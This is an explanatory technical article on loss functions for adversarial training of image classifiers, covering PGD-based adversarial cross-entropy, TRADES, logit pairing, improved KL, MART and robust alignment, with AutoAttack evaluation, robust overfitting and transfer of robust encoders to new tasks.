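# Loss functions for adversarially robust training and their effect on transferable representations

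## What do adversarial training and transfer learning involve?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to classify inputs correctly even after an attacker has altered them slightly. Transfer learning reuses a trained network on a different task, usually because there is too little labelled data for the new task, or too little computing power, to train a network from scratch. People combine the two when they want to reuse a network that resists attack. Both depend on the loss function, the formula that scores how wrong the network's output is, because training adjusts the network's weights to lower that score. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

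### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image that a network misclassifies because of a change too small for people to notice. They used optimisation to search for changes that raised the network's error. Random noise does far less damage. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

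A linear model shows how tiny changes can add up. Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, take a model whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, $w^\top x$. An attacker who may move each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the ones with negative weights, and the output becomes

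$$w^\top x + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With thousands of pixels, that sum can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is very small. The most popular kind of deep network is piecewise linear, and the notes give this as one hypothesis for why adversarial examples exist.

The limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget, depends on a norm, which measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

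On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Image files store the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 before an attack. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attacker change every intensity by up to 8 levels, for example from 120 to anywhere between 112 and 128. Some papers write the same budget as $\varepsilon = 8$. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8 levels produces a change with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 commonly used for CIFAR-10.

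Croce and Hein (2020) formally define an adversarial example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. For an image $x$ that a classifier correctly puts in class $y$, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if the classifier puts it in another class, $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$, and all its pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that it remains a valid image.

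### Adversarial cross-entropy

A classifier produces one score $s_j$ for each class, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

If the correct class gets a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6.

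Ordinary training minimises the average of this loss over unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the change to the image, and $S$ for the set of changes within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. The formula is appealing because a low value amounts to a guarantee. If the worst allowed change to an image leaves the loss below about 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), the correct class keeps more than half the probability, so no attack within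 the budget can succeed on that image.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of the attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Each step of the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips any value outside the allowed range (the operation $\Pi$). For the earlier pixel intensity of 120, a budget of 8 allows values from 112 to 128. PGD starts from a random point in this range, say 125. If raising the intensity raises the loss, the first step, with a step size of 2, moves it to 127. The second would move it to 129, so it is clipped to 128.

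For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) requires less computation because it takes a single step the size of the whole budget. At this budget, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow set of examples it produces but had no resistance to PGD.

One step of adversarial training then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
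2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to get an altered image $x'$.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the cross-entropy on them, and update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x', y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The last step needs justification because the worst-case image itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem provides it by showing that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function at the point where it reaches that maximum. The theorem does not strictly cover deep networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in practice the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. Adversarial training also takes more computing time. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of ways to adapt existing networks for robustness, puts the computing time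 for training with a ten-step attack at about ten times that of ordinary training.

The loss in this procedure is adversarial cross-entropy, which papers call AT, PGD-AT or Classic AT. It is the baseline for every alternative, such as TRADES and contrastive losses. TRADES combines clean cross-entropy with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Contrastive losses pull the representations of matching inputs together and push others apart.

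### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack with a stated budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. At a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Any such figure is an upper bound, because an attack can fail on an image even when an adversarial example exists.

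Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. But they tested only their own networks, and PGD can fail badly on others. Croce and Hein blame its fixed step size and the use of cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The network becomes harder for PGD to attack but no more robust, because every classification stays the same.

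AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

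Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under the full set of attacks. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, but even a three-point correction matters when the difference between two losses may be no larger. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test.

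### Reusing a network on a new task

For transfer, a classifier can be treated as two parts. The encoder (or backbone) turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the head, a final linear layer, turns the features into class scores. A new task usually has different classes, so the head has to be replaced. The remaining choices are whether to change the encoder too and whether to include an attack when training on the new task.

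Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only the new head. In standard linear probing the head learns from clean images, and in adversarial linear probing it learns from adversarial examples. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, on either clean images or adversarial examples. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, call linear probing "fixed-feature" transfer and full fine-tuning "full-network" transfer.

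The choice of adaptation method can change the result even when the encoder is the same. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared three of the four options on an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial cross-entropy. Pretraining and adaptation both used CIFAR-10, so the figures show the effect of the adaptation method without the difficulty of a new dataset. Robust accuracy is measured under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

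| Method | Weights that change | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probing | Head only | Clean | 79.77% | 44.40% |
| Adversarial linear probing | Head only | Adversarial | 79.06% | 46.75% |
| Clean full fine-tuning | All | Clean | Not tested | Not tested |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | All | Adversarial | 79.86% | 49.89% |

Fan and colleagues left out full fine-tuning on clean images because, they said, a network cannot keep its robustness through it. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues had observed this loss in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (2019). They retrained adversarially trained networks on clean images, starting with the layers nearest the output and gradually including earlier ones. Robustness survived when they retrained only the last layers, but dropped suddenly when they included earlier layers. Robustness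 therefore depends largely on the encoder, and training on clean images can erase it.

The two kinds of linear probing therefore test more directly how a loss affects the features. Standard linear probing is the stricter of the two, because any robustness on the new task has to come from the encoder. Adversarial full fine-tuning adds some robustness itself, so a good score is weaker evidence about the loss used to train the encoder.

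### Three meanings of "transfer"

Papers use the word for three different things, sometimes without saying which.

Clean transfer is clean accuracy on a new task when the encoder is reused, and robustness transfer is robust accuracy on that task. Salman and colleagues measured clean transfer on 12 image datasets. They used adversarially trained encoders but did not attack the resulting classifiers.

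The encoder that transfers better by clean accuracy can transfer worse by robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images similar to those in CIFAR-10, in the ordinary way and another with adversarial cross-entropy. They then froze both encoders and trained new heads on clean CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary encoder reached 83.05% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one 72.05%. Under a twenty-step PGD attack at 8/255, the ordinary encoder scored 0.00% and the adversarially trained one 17.70%. Robustness transferred only in part, since a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself reached 45.84% under the same attack.

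The remaining meaning of transfer concerns attacks. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision systems, defines transferability as how well adversarial examples work on models other than the one that generated them. An attacker who cannot see the target's weights relies on this, because the examples have to be generated on a substitute model. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that their examples often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different images. How the substitute was trained also matters. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD examples generated on other copies of it. Accuracy stayed at 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training and fell to 64.2% when the copy had adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the same pattern more broadly, with adversarially trained models producing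 the examples that transfer best. Attack transferability does not measure whether an encoder's features suit a new task, so a high score is not evidence of clean transfer or robustness transfer.

### What a choice of loss has to settle

Even the best adversarially trained models are still less accurate on clean data than ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation budget of 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy. On average, the clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models at that budget was 7.59 points lower than that of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. These gaps reflect extra training data and other choices as well as the loss function, so they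 do not show how much any particular loss reduces clean accuracy.

The choice between adversarial cross-entropy and its alternatives depends on how much each loss lowers clean accuracy in exchange for robustness, and on which loss produces more reusable features, judged separately by clean transfer and robustness transfer.

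## How do the alternatives to cross-entropy balance accuracy and robustness?

The main alternatives still use adversarial training but change what the loss measures, and sometimes what the attack tries to increase. Most add a penalty for predictions that differ between the clean image $x$ and the altered image $x'$. Below, $f(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities the network gives for $x$, and $f_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class.

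### What adversarial cross-entropy leaves out

Adversarial cross-entropy is $-\log f_y(x')$. The clean image sets the centre of the region the attacker may search, but the loss does not include the network's output on that image. The loss still limits the clean loss indirectly, because the clean image lies within that region. If PGD finds the worst allowed change, the clean loss cannot exceed the adversarial loss, though it can be anywhere below it.

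Two networks that choose between two classes might both give an image's correct class a probability of 0.6 under attack. On the clean image, network A might give it 0.9 and network B 0.7. Adversarial cross-entropy would be $-\log 0.6 = 0.511$ for both, so the loss would not favour A, even though A is more confident in the correct class on the clean image and does equally well under attack.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) pointed out a related omission in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Adversarial training teaches the network that $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same class, but not that $x'$ is a version of $x$ rather than some other image of that class.

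### How TRADES splits robust error

TRADES, the best-known alternative, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They began with robust error, the share of images that a network gets wrong when the attacker may make any change within the budget. An image can end up in that share in two ways. Either the network already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly but the image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. No image falls into both groups, so the shares add up:

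$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, had a natural error of 12.7% and, judging by its accuracy under twenty-step PGD, a boundary error of at least 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack came from images that it classified correctly when unperturbed but that lay too close to the decision boundary.

Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase its robust error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a switch. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can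 change its answer. The example is harsher than image classification because the correct label itself changes within the attacker's budget, so it doesn't show how much the two errors must conflict on photographs.

To train against both errors, Zhang and colleagues needed a loss that gradient descent can lower. They couldn't use the number of mistakes, because a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change any classification. They derived a substitute for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ or $-1$ and a network whose output $g(x)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other.

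1. A natural error occurs when $g(x)$ and $y$ have opposite signs. A surrogate loss $\phi(g(x)\,y)$, such as the logistic loss, is large in that case and small when the signs agree.
2. A boundary error requires a correct prediction on $x$ and an allowed $x'$ on the other side of the boundary, where $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ have opposite signs.
3. Dropping the requirement that the prediction on $x$ is correct can only increase the count, so the result is still an upper bound. The label has now disappeared from this part.
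4. The same surrogate, applied to the worst allowed $x'$, replaces the count: $\max_{x'} \phi(g(x)\,g(x')/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant.

The training objective is the sum of the two surrogates. The accuracy term compares the model's prediction on the clean input with the label, and the robustness term compares its prediction on the attacked input with its prediction on the clean input. Adversarial cross-entropy is also an upper bound on robust error, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this bound may be loose and may not capture the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

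Zhang and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight, meaning that it is almost exact for some data and some network. The proof covers two classes, and they call the extension to many classes a heuristic. They also leave out of the training loss a transformation that the theorem applies to the accuracy term, and rely on $\lambda$ to compensate. The theory is a good reason to try the loss, but it gives no guarantee for a deep network with ten classes.

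With many classes, the usual form is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big), \qquad \beta = 1/\lambda.$$

CE is cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

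The PGD attack now searches for the $x'$ that maximizes the KL penalty instead of cross-entropy. It cannot start at $x$, where the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a very small amount of random noise to $x$. Neither the attack nor the penalty needs a label, so a trainer can also compute the penalty on unlabelled images.

### What β controls

Networks A and B, which adversarial cross-entropy could not tell apart, get different scores from TRADES.

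| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-class probability, clean | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Correct-class probability, attacked | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| KL penalty before weighting | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.46 | 0.49 |

A's clean cross-entropy is 0.251 lower than B's, but its KL penalty is 0.205 higher. The penalty is weighted by $\beta$, so A has the lower total loss when $\beta$ is below about 1.2, and B does above that.

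β sets how heavily the loss weighs agreement between clean and attacked predictions against confidence on clean images. Greater agreement does not always mean greater robustness. B does no better than A under attack, and its loss is lower at β = 6 only because it is less confident about the clean image. Training can reduce the KL penalty by raising the attacked prediction towards the clean one, which makes the network more robust, or by lowering the clean prediction towards the attacked one, which does not. B still classifies this image correctly because 0.7 is the highest probability, but a similar drop in confidence could cause an error on an image that the network only just classifies correctly.

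A network that gives the same output for every image has a KL penalty of zero. In the example with switching labels, Zhang and colleagues note that their objective leads to the constant classifier as β approaches infinity and to the classifier that follows every switch as β approaches zero. They set β to 1 or 6 for their main experiments. When they varied it between 0.1 and 5 on CIFAR-10, each increase lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, so within that range the penalty did more than flatten the clean predictions.

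### Matching raw scores instead of probabilities

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan and colleagues proposed before TRADES appeared, also penalises disagreement between $x$ and $x'$. It compares the raw class scores $s(x)$, known as logits:

$$L_{\text{ALP}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) + \lambda\, \|s(x) - s(x')\|_2^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is simply the weight of the penalty. The attack is ordinary PGD on cross-entropy.

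Logit pairing uses the label as a target for both the clean image and the attacked image $x'$. In TRADES, the attacked image's only target is the network's own prediction on the clean image, so if that prediction is wrong, the KL penalty pulls the attacked prediction towards the wrong class. In logit pairing, the cross-entropy on $x'$ counters this by pulling the attacked prediction towards the correct class.

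The squared distance between scores can also be large when the KL divergence is zero or close to it. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the scores (5, 2) and (3, 0) give identical probabilities. Their KL divergence is zero, but their squared distance is 8. Logit pairing also keeps pulling the clean and adversarial predictions together at high confidence, where KL has little effect. For example, if the correct class has a probability of 0.99999 on the clean image and 0.999 under attack, the KL divergence is below 0.001, but the gap between the two class scores has shrunk by 4.6.

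A network can easily reduce the distance between scores by making all of them small, and Kannan and colleagues found evidence of this. As a control, they tried clean logit pairing, which matches the scores of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. Although this involves no attack and gives no information about which images belong together, it led to high robust accuracy under PGD on two datasets of digits. They suspected that the penalty was discouraging large scores and so overconfidence, and they found that penalising the size of the scores directly ("logit squeezing") worked even better on handwritten digits. This makes a gain from logit pairing hard to interpret, because small scores can hinder PGD's search without making the network robust. Later researchers concluded that clean pairing and squeezing had done just that.

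### What the KL penalty does to the gradient

The two ways of lowering the KL penalty in TRADES show up in its gradient. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, worked out how the penalty acts on the scores of each image. For the attacked image, the gradient is the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial s_j(x')} = f_j(x') - f_j(x).$$

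This is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with the clean probabilities in place of the label. For the clean image, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial s_j(x)} = \sum_k f_j(x) f_k(x)\,\big[d_{jk}(x) - d_{jk}(x')\big], \qquad d_{jk}(x) = s_j(x) - s_k(x).$$

The KL penalty's gradient with respect to the clean scores matches that of a weighted squared error. For each pair of classes, this error is the squared difference between their score gap on the clean image and their score gap on the attacked image, weighted by the product of their clean probabilities. In training, the KL penalty is therefore equivalent to a cross-entropy that moves the attacked scores plus a squared error that moves the clean scores.

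For network A, the gradient of the KL penalty with respect to the attacked score of the correct class is $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$. Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty raises this score. The score gap is 2.20 on the clean image and 0.41 under attack, so the gradient for the clean score of the correct class is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1.79 = 0.16$, and the penalty lowers that score. Clean cross-entropy raises it with a gradient of $-0.1$, but the KL penalty outweighs this once β exceeds about 0.62. If the scores could move freely, training with TRADES would make A less confident about this clean image even at β = 1.

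Cui and colleagues identified two weaknesses in the KL penalty. The first is that its squared-error term changes only the clean scores. This matters most in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to copy the predictions of a larger, fixed one. The fixed network's scores take the place of the clean scores, and since they cannot change, the squared-error term has no effect. In adversarial training both sets of scores can change, so this weakness matters less.

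The other weakness is that the weights come from the network's prediction on a single image, and that prediction may be wrong. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities dog 0.7, truck 0.2 and cat 0.1. The dog–truck pair gets a weight of 0.14, dog–cat gets 0.07 and cat–truck gets 0.02, so the squared error puts the most weight on two classes that are both wrong.

Their replacement, the improved KL loss (IKL), deals with both:

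$$L_{\text{IKL}} = \frac{a}{4} \sum_{j,k} \bar f_j\, \bar f_k \,\big[d_{jk}(x) - d_{jk}(x')\big]^2 \;-\; b \sum_j f_j(x) \log f_j(x').$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two parts. In the squared error, gradients now flow to the attacked scores as well as the clean ones. The weights use $\bar f$, the average probabilities over all images of the correct class, and training treats these weights as constants. It also treats $f(x)$ in the cross-entropy part as a constant, as the original decomposition does. If the average for cats is cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and truck 0.1, the pair cat–dog gets a weight of 0.18 and dog–truck gets 0.03, regardless of the network's prediction for the individual image. IKL replaces the KL penalty in TRADES, and clean cross-entropy stays in the loss.

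The class averages appear to matter far more than the symmetry. When Cui and colleagues added the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100, letting the squared error adjust the scores for attacked images made little difference, but using class averages raised both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This is consistent with the asymmetry mainly being a problem for distillation.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add a smoother weight function in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. They report that it makes training easier in distillation, particularly for classes to which the larger network gives a high probability. Such classes may be difficult because the product of probabilities that weights the squared error becomes very small. With two classes and a prediction of 0.999, the weight is about 0.001, so the weighted error is close to zero even when the score gaps are far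 apart.

### MART puts more weight on misclassified images

TRADES and logit pairing apply the same penalty weight to every image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether all training images should be treated the same way in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. During training, the network misclassifies many clean images. By definition, these images cannot yield adversarial examples, but adversarial cross-entropy treats them like the rest.

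In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial cross-entropy until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They set aside the 13% it got wrong and an equally large group it got right, then retrained the network several times, treating one of these groups differently each time.

- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked sharply reduced robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. Leaving the correctly classified group unattacked reduced it only slightly.
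- Attacking the misclassified images with single-step FGSM instead of PGD made almost no difference.
- Adding a KL penalty to the misclassified images raised robust accuracy considerably. The same penalty on the correctly classified group helped less.

For misclassified images, the choice of loss mattered more than the strength of the attack. There is also a reason in principle to treat them differently from correctly classified images. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, any change of class under attack is an error, which adversarial cross-entropy already penalizes, so a separate penalty on changes is redundant. If the network misclassifies the clean image, its prediction can stay the same under attack and still be wrong. Wang, Zou and colleagues argue that learning to classify such an image correctly under attack may be too hard, but that the penalty on changes at least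 encourages a stable output.

Their loss is called MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training):

$$L_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}(f(x'), y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)\,\big(1 - f_y(x)\big).$$

The factor $1 - f_y(x)$ lowers the KL weight gradually as the model assigns more probability to the correct class on the clean image, rather than splitting images into right and wrong. With the usual $\lambda$ of 6, the weight is 5.4 when that probability is 0.1 and 0.6 when it is 0.9. TRADES at β = 6 would use a weight of 6 in both cases.

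BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which adds a margin term to adversarial cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(f(x'), y) = -\log f_y(x') - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x')\big).$$

The margin term depends on the wrong class with the highest probability. When the correct class has a probability of 0.6, BCE is 0.87 if the two wrong classes have 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.73 if they have 0.2 each. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.51 in both cases. The attack still maximises ordinary cross-entropy.

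MART gives networks A and B nearly the same loss. The boosted cross-entropy is 1.02 for both, and at $\lambda = 6$ the weighted KL penalty is 0.14 for A and 0.04 for B. B's loss is therefore lower by only 0.10, compared with 0.98 under TRADES at β = 6. With the attacked probability fixed at 0.6, MART's penalty is zero at a clean probability of 0.6, peaks near 0.88 and returns to zero as the clean probability approaches 1. A network can therefore avoid the penalty by being very confident and correct on the clean image, which is impossible under TRADES. However, MART contains no clean cross-entropy. The label influences the clean prediction only through the weighting factor, and otherwise the network has to learn about clean images from their attacked versions. MART therefore protects clean accuracy less directly than TRADES does.

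### Robust Alignment reduces the attack near the boundary

The losses discussed so far use the full attack budget on every training image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) question this for boundary samples, which they define as images that the network classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify with a tenth of the budget. With the usual budget of 8/255, that is a change of at most 0.8/255.

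In experiments with ResNet-18 networks (a common 18-layer design) trained on CIFAR-10, weakening the attack on images near the decision boundary to a tenth of the budget, or to nothing, hardly affected robust accuracy. The tenth-budget attack also improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on images farther from the boundary greatly reduced robustness. The proposed explanation is that a full-strength attack on an image near the boundary acts as noise, complicating the boundary without helping the network learn a pattern that holds for new images.

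They go on to question the idea behind consistency penalties. A robust network must keep its classification under attack, but they see no need for its internal features to stay still. Their target, which they call robust alignment, is that features should change in proportion to the image. If $h(x)$ is the output of any layer, they ask that for every fraction $\mu$ between 0 and 1

$$h\big(x + \mu(x' - x)\big) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x') - h(x)\big).$$

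Wang, Ye and colleagues present as a guiding idea that half the change to an image should cause half the change in its features, but they do not optimise this directly. This property would not make a network robust on its own, because a purely linear model satisfies it exactly and can still be easy to attack. Resistance to attack still has to come from the cross-entropy on attacked images.

The penalty that they use in practice builds on *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), whose method makes two randomly altered copies of an image, for example with different crops or flips, attacks both, and penalises differences between the two attacked predictions. Wang, Ye and colleagues blend the copies instead. Call the copies $u$ and $v$ and their attacked versions $u'$ and $v'$. The new penalty compares the prediction on a blend of the attacked copies with the same blend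 of the clean predictions:

$$D = \mathrm{JS}\Big(f\big(r u' + (1-r) v'\big),\; r f(u) + (1-r) f(v)\Big).$$

The blending fraction $r$ is random. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that averages the KL divergences of the two predictions from their midpoint. Suppose there are two classes, the network assigns the correct one a probability of 0.9 on $u$ and 0.7 on $v$, and $r$ is 0.5. The target probability is then 0.8. If the network assigns that class 0.6 on the blended attacked image, the penalty is about 0.024.

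According to the paper's theorem, which assumes a budget close to zero, the penalty acts on the derivatives of the network's output. The paper describes the penalty as covering derivatives of all orders, but the sum in the theorem begins with the second derivative. The penalty therefore discourages curvature but does not limit the slope. This agrees with the definition of robust alignment, which also ignores the slope of a linear model.

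The complete method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), computes the loss for each image as follows.

1. Attack the image with a tenth of the budget.
2. If the network still classifies it correctly, compute cross-entropy on an image attacked with the full budget. If not, compute it on the weakly attacked image from step 1.
3. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, add $\lambda D$, with $\lambda$ normally set to 1. The attacks on $u$ and $v$ use the full budget even for boundary samples.

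Like MART, RAAT in its basic form does not use cross-entropy on clean images. It aims for clean accuracy by weakening the attack on some images and by using clean predictions as the target in $D$. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the weaker attack and the new penalty separately on CIFAR-10, and each improved both clean and robust accuracy.

Step 2 also gives only a tenth of the budget to images that the network misclassifies without an attack, because it almost always misclassifies them under the weak attack too. Step 3 then excludes them from the penalty. These images mattered most in the MART experiments, where leaving them unattacked sharply reduced robust accuracy. The RAAT experiments could hardly have revealed such a loss, because their baseline already trained on misclassified images without attacking them. The variant RAAT++ restores some of the emphasis on these images by using MART's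 boosted cross-entropy and adding MART's weighted KL penalty, computed with the full-budget attack.

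## How much does the choice of loss change the trade-off between accuracy and robustness?

When researchers train networks in the same way and test them with strong attacks, switching between these losses usually changes robust accuracy by about one percentage point. Clean accuracy changes more, by almost nine points in one comparison. Early papers reported much larger gains in robustness, but a good part of that came from stopping training at the right moment.

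### Early stopping

In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard listed the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the original TRADES network at 53.08%. Both had the same architecture, so the TRADES loss seemed to raise robust accuracy by nine points.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found a simpler explanation for most of the gap. They trained a network with adversarial cross-entropy and tracked its error on test images attacked with ten-step PGD. The error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. This rarely happens in ordinary training, so researchers were used to training for as long as they could.

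TRADES overfits too. Its published robust error of 43.4% came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. When they also stopped the baseline early and tested it with the twenty-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper, its error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES figure. They chose the stopping point using test images, which makes the error look lower than it should. But on a smaller network, choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images worked almost as well, giving 46.9% error compared with 46.7% using test images.

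### TRADES and MART under matched training

Rice and colleagues concluded that the original method could match the newer ones, but they had tested with PGD, not AutoAttack. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with early stopping for every loss and a stronger test, which combined parts of AutoAttack with another attack. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet (a common design with extra-wide layers) both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 additional web images labelled by another classifier.

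| Loss | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES raised robust accuracy by about one point over the baseline, both with and without the extra images. MART raised it by as much without the extra images but not at all with them. The TRADES gain is probably real, since the baseline's robust accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points over ten training runs. Without extra images, the drop in clean accuracy under TRADES is harder to estimate, because the baseline's clean accuracy varied by 1.2 points. With extra images, the variation was much smaller, and TRADES was 2.6 points below the baseline in clean accuracy.

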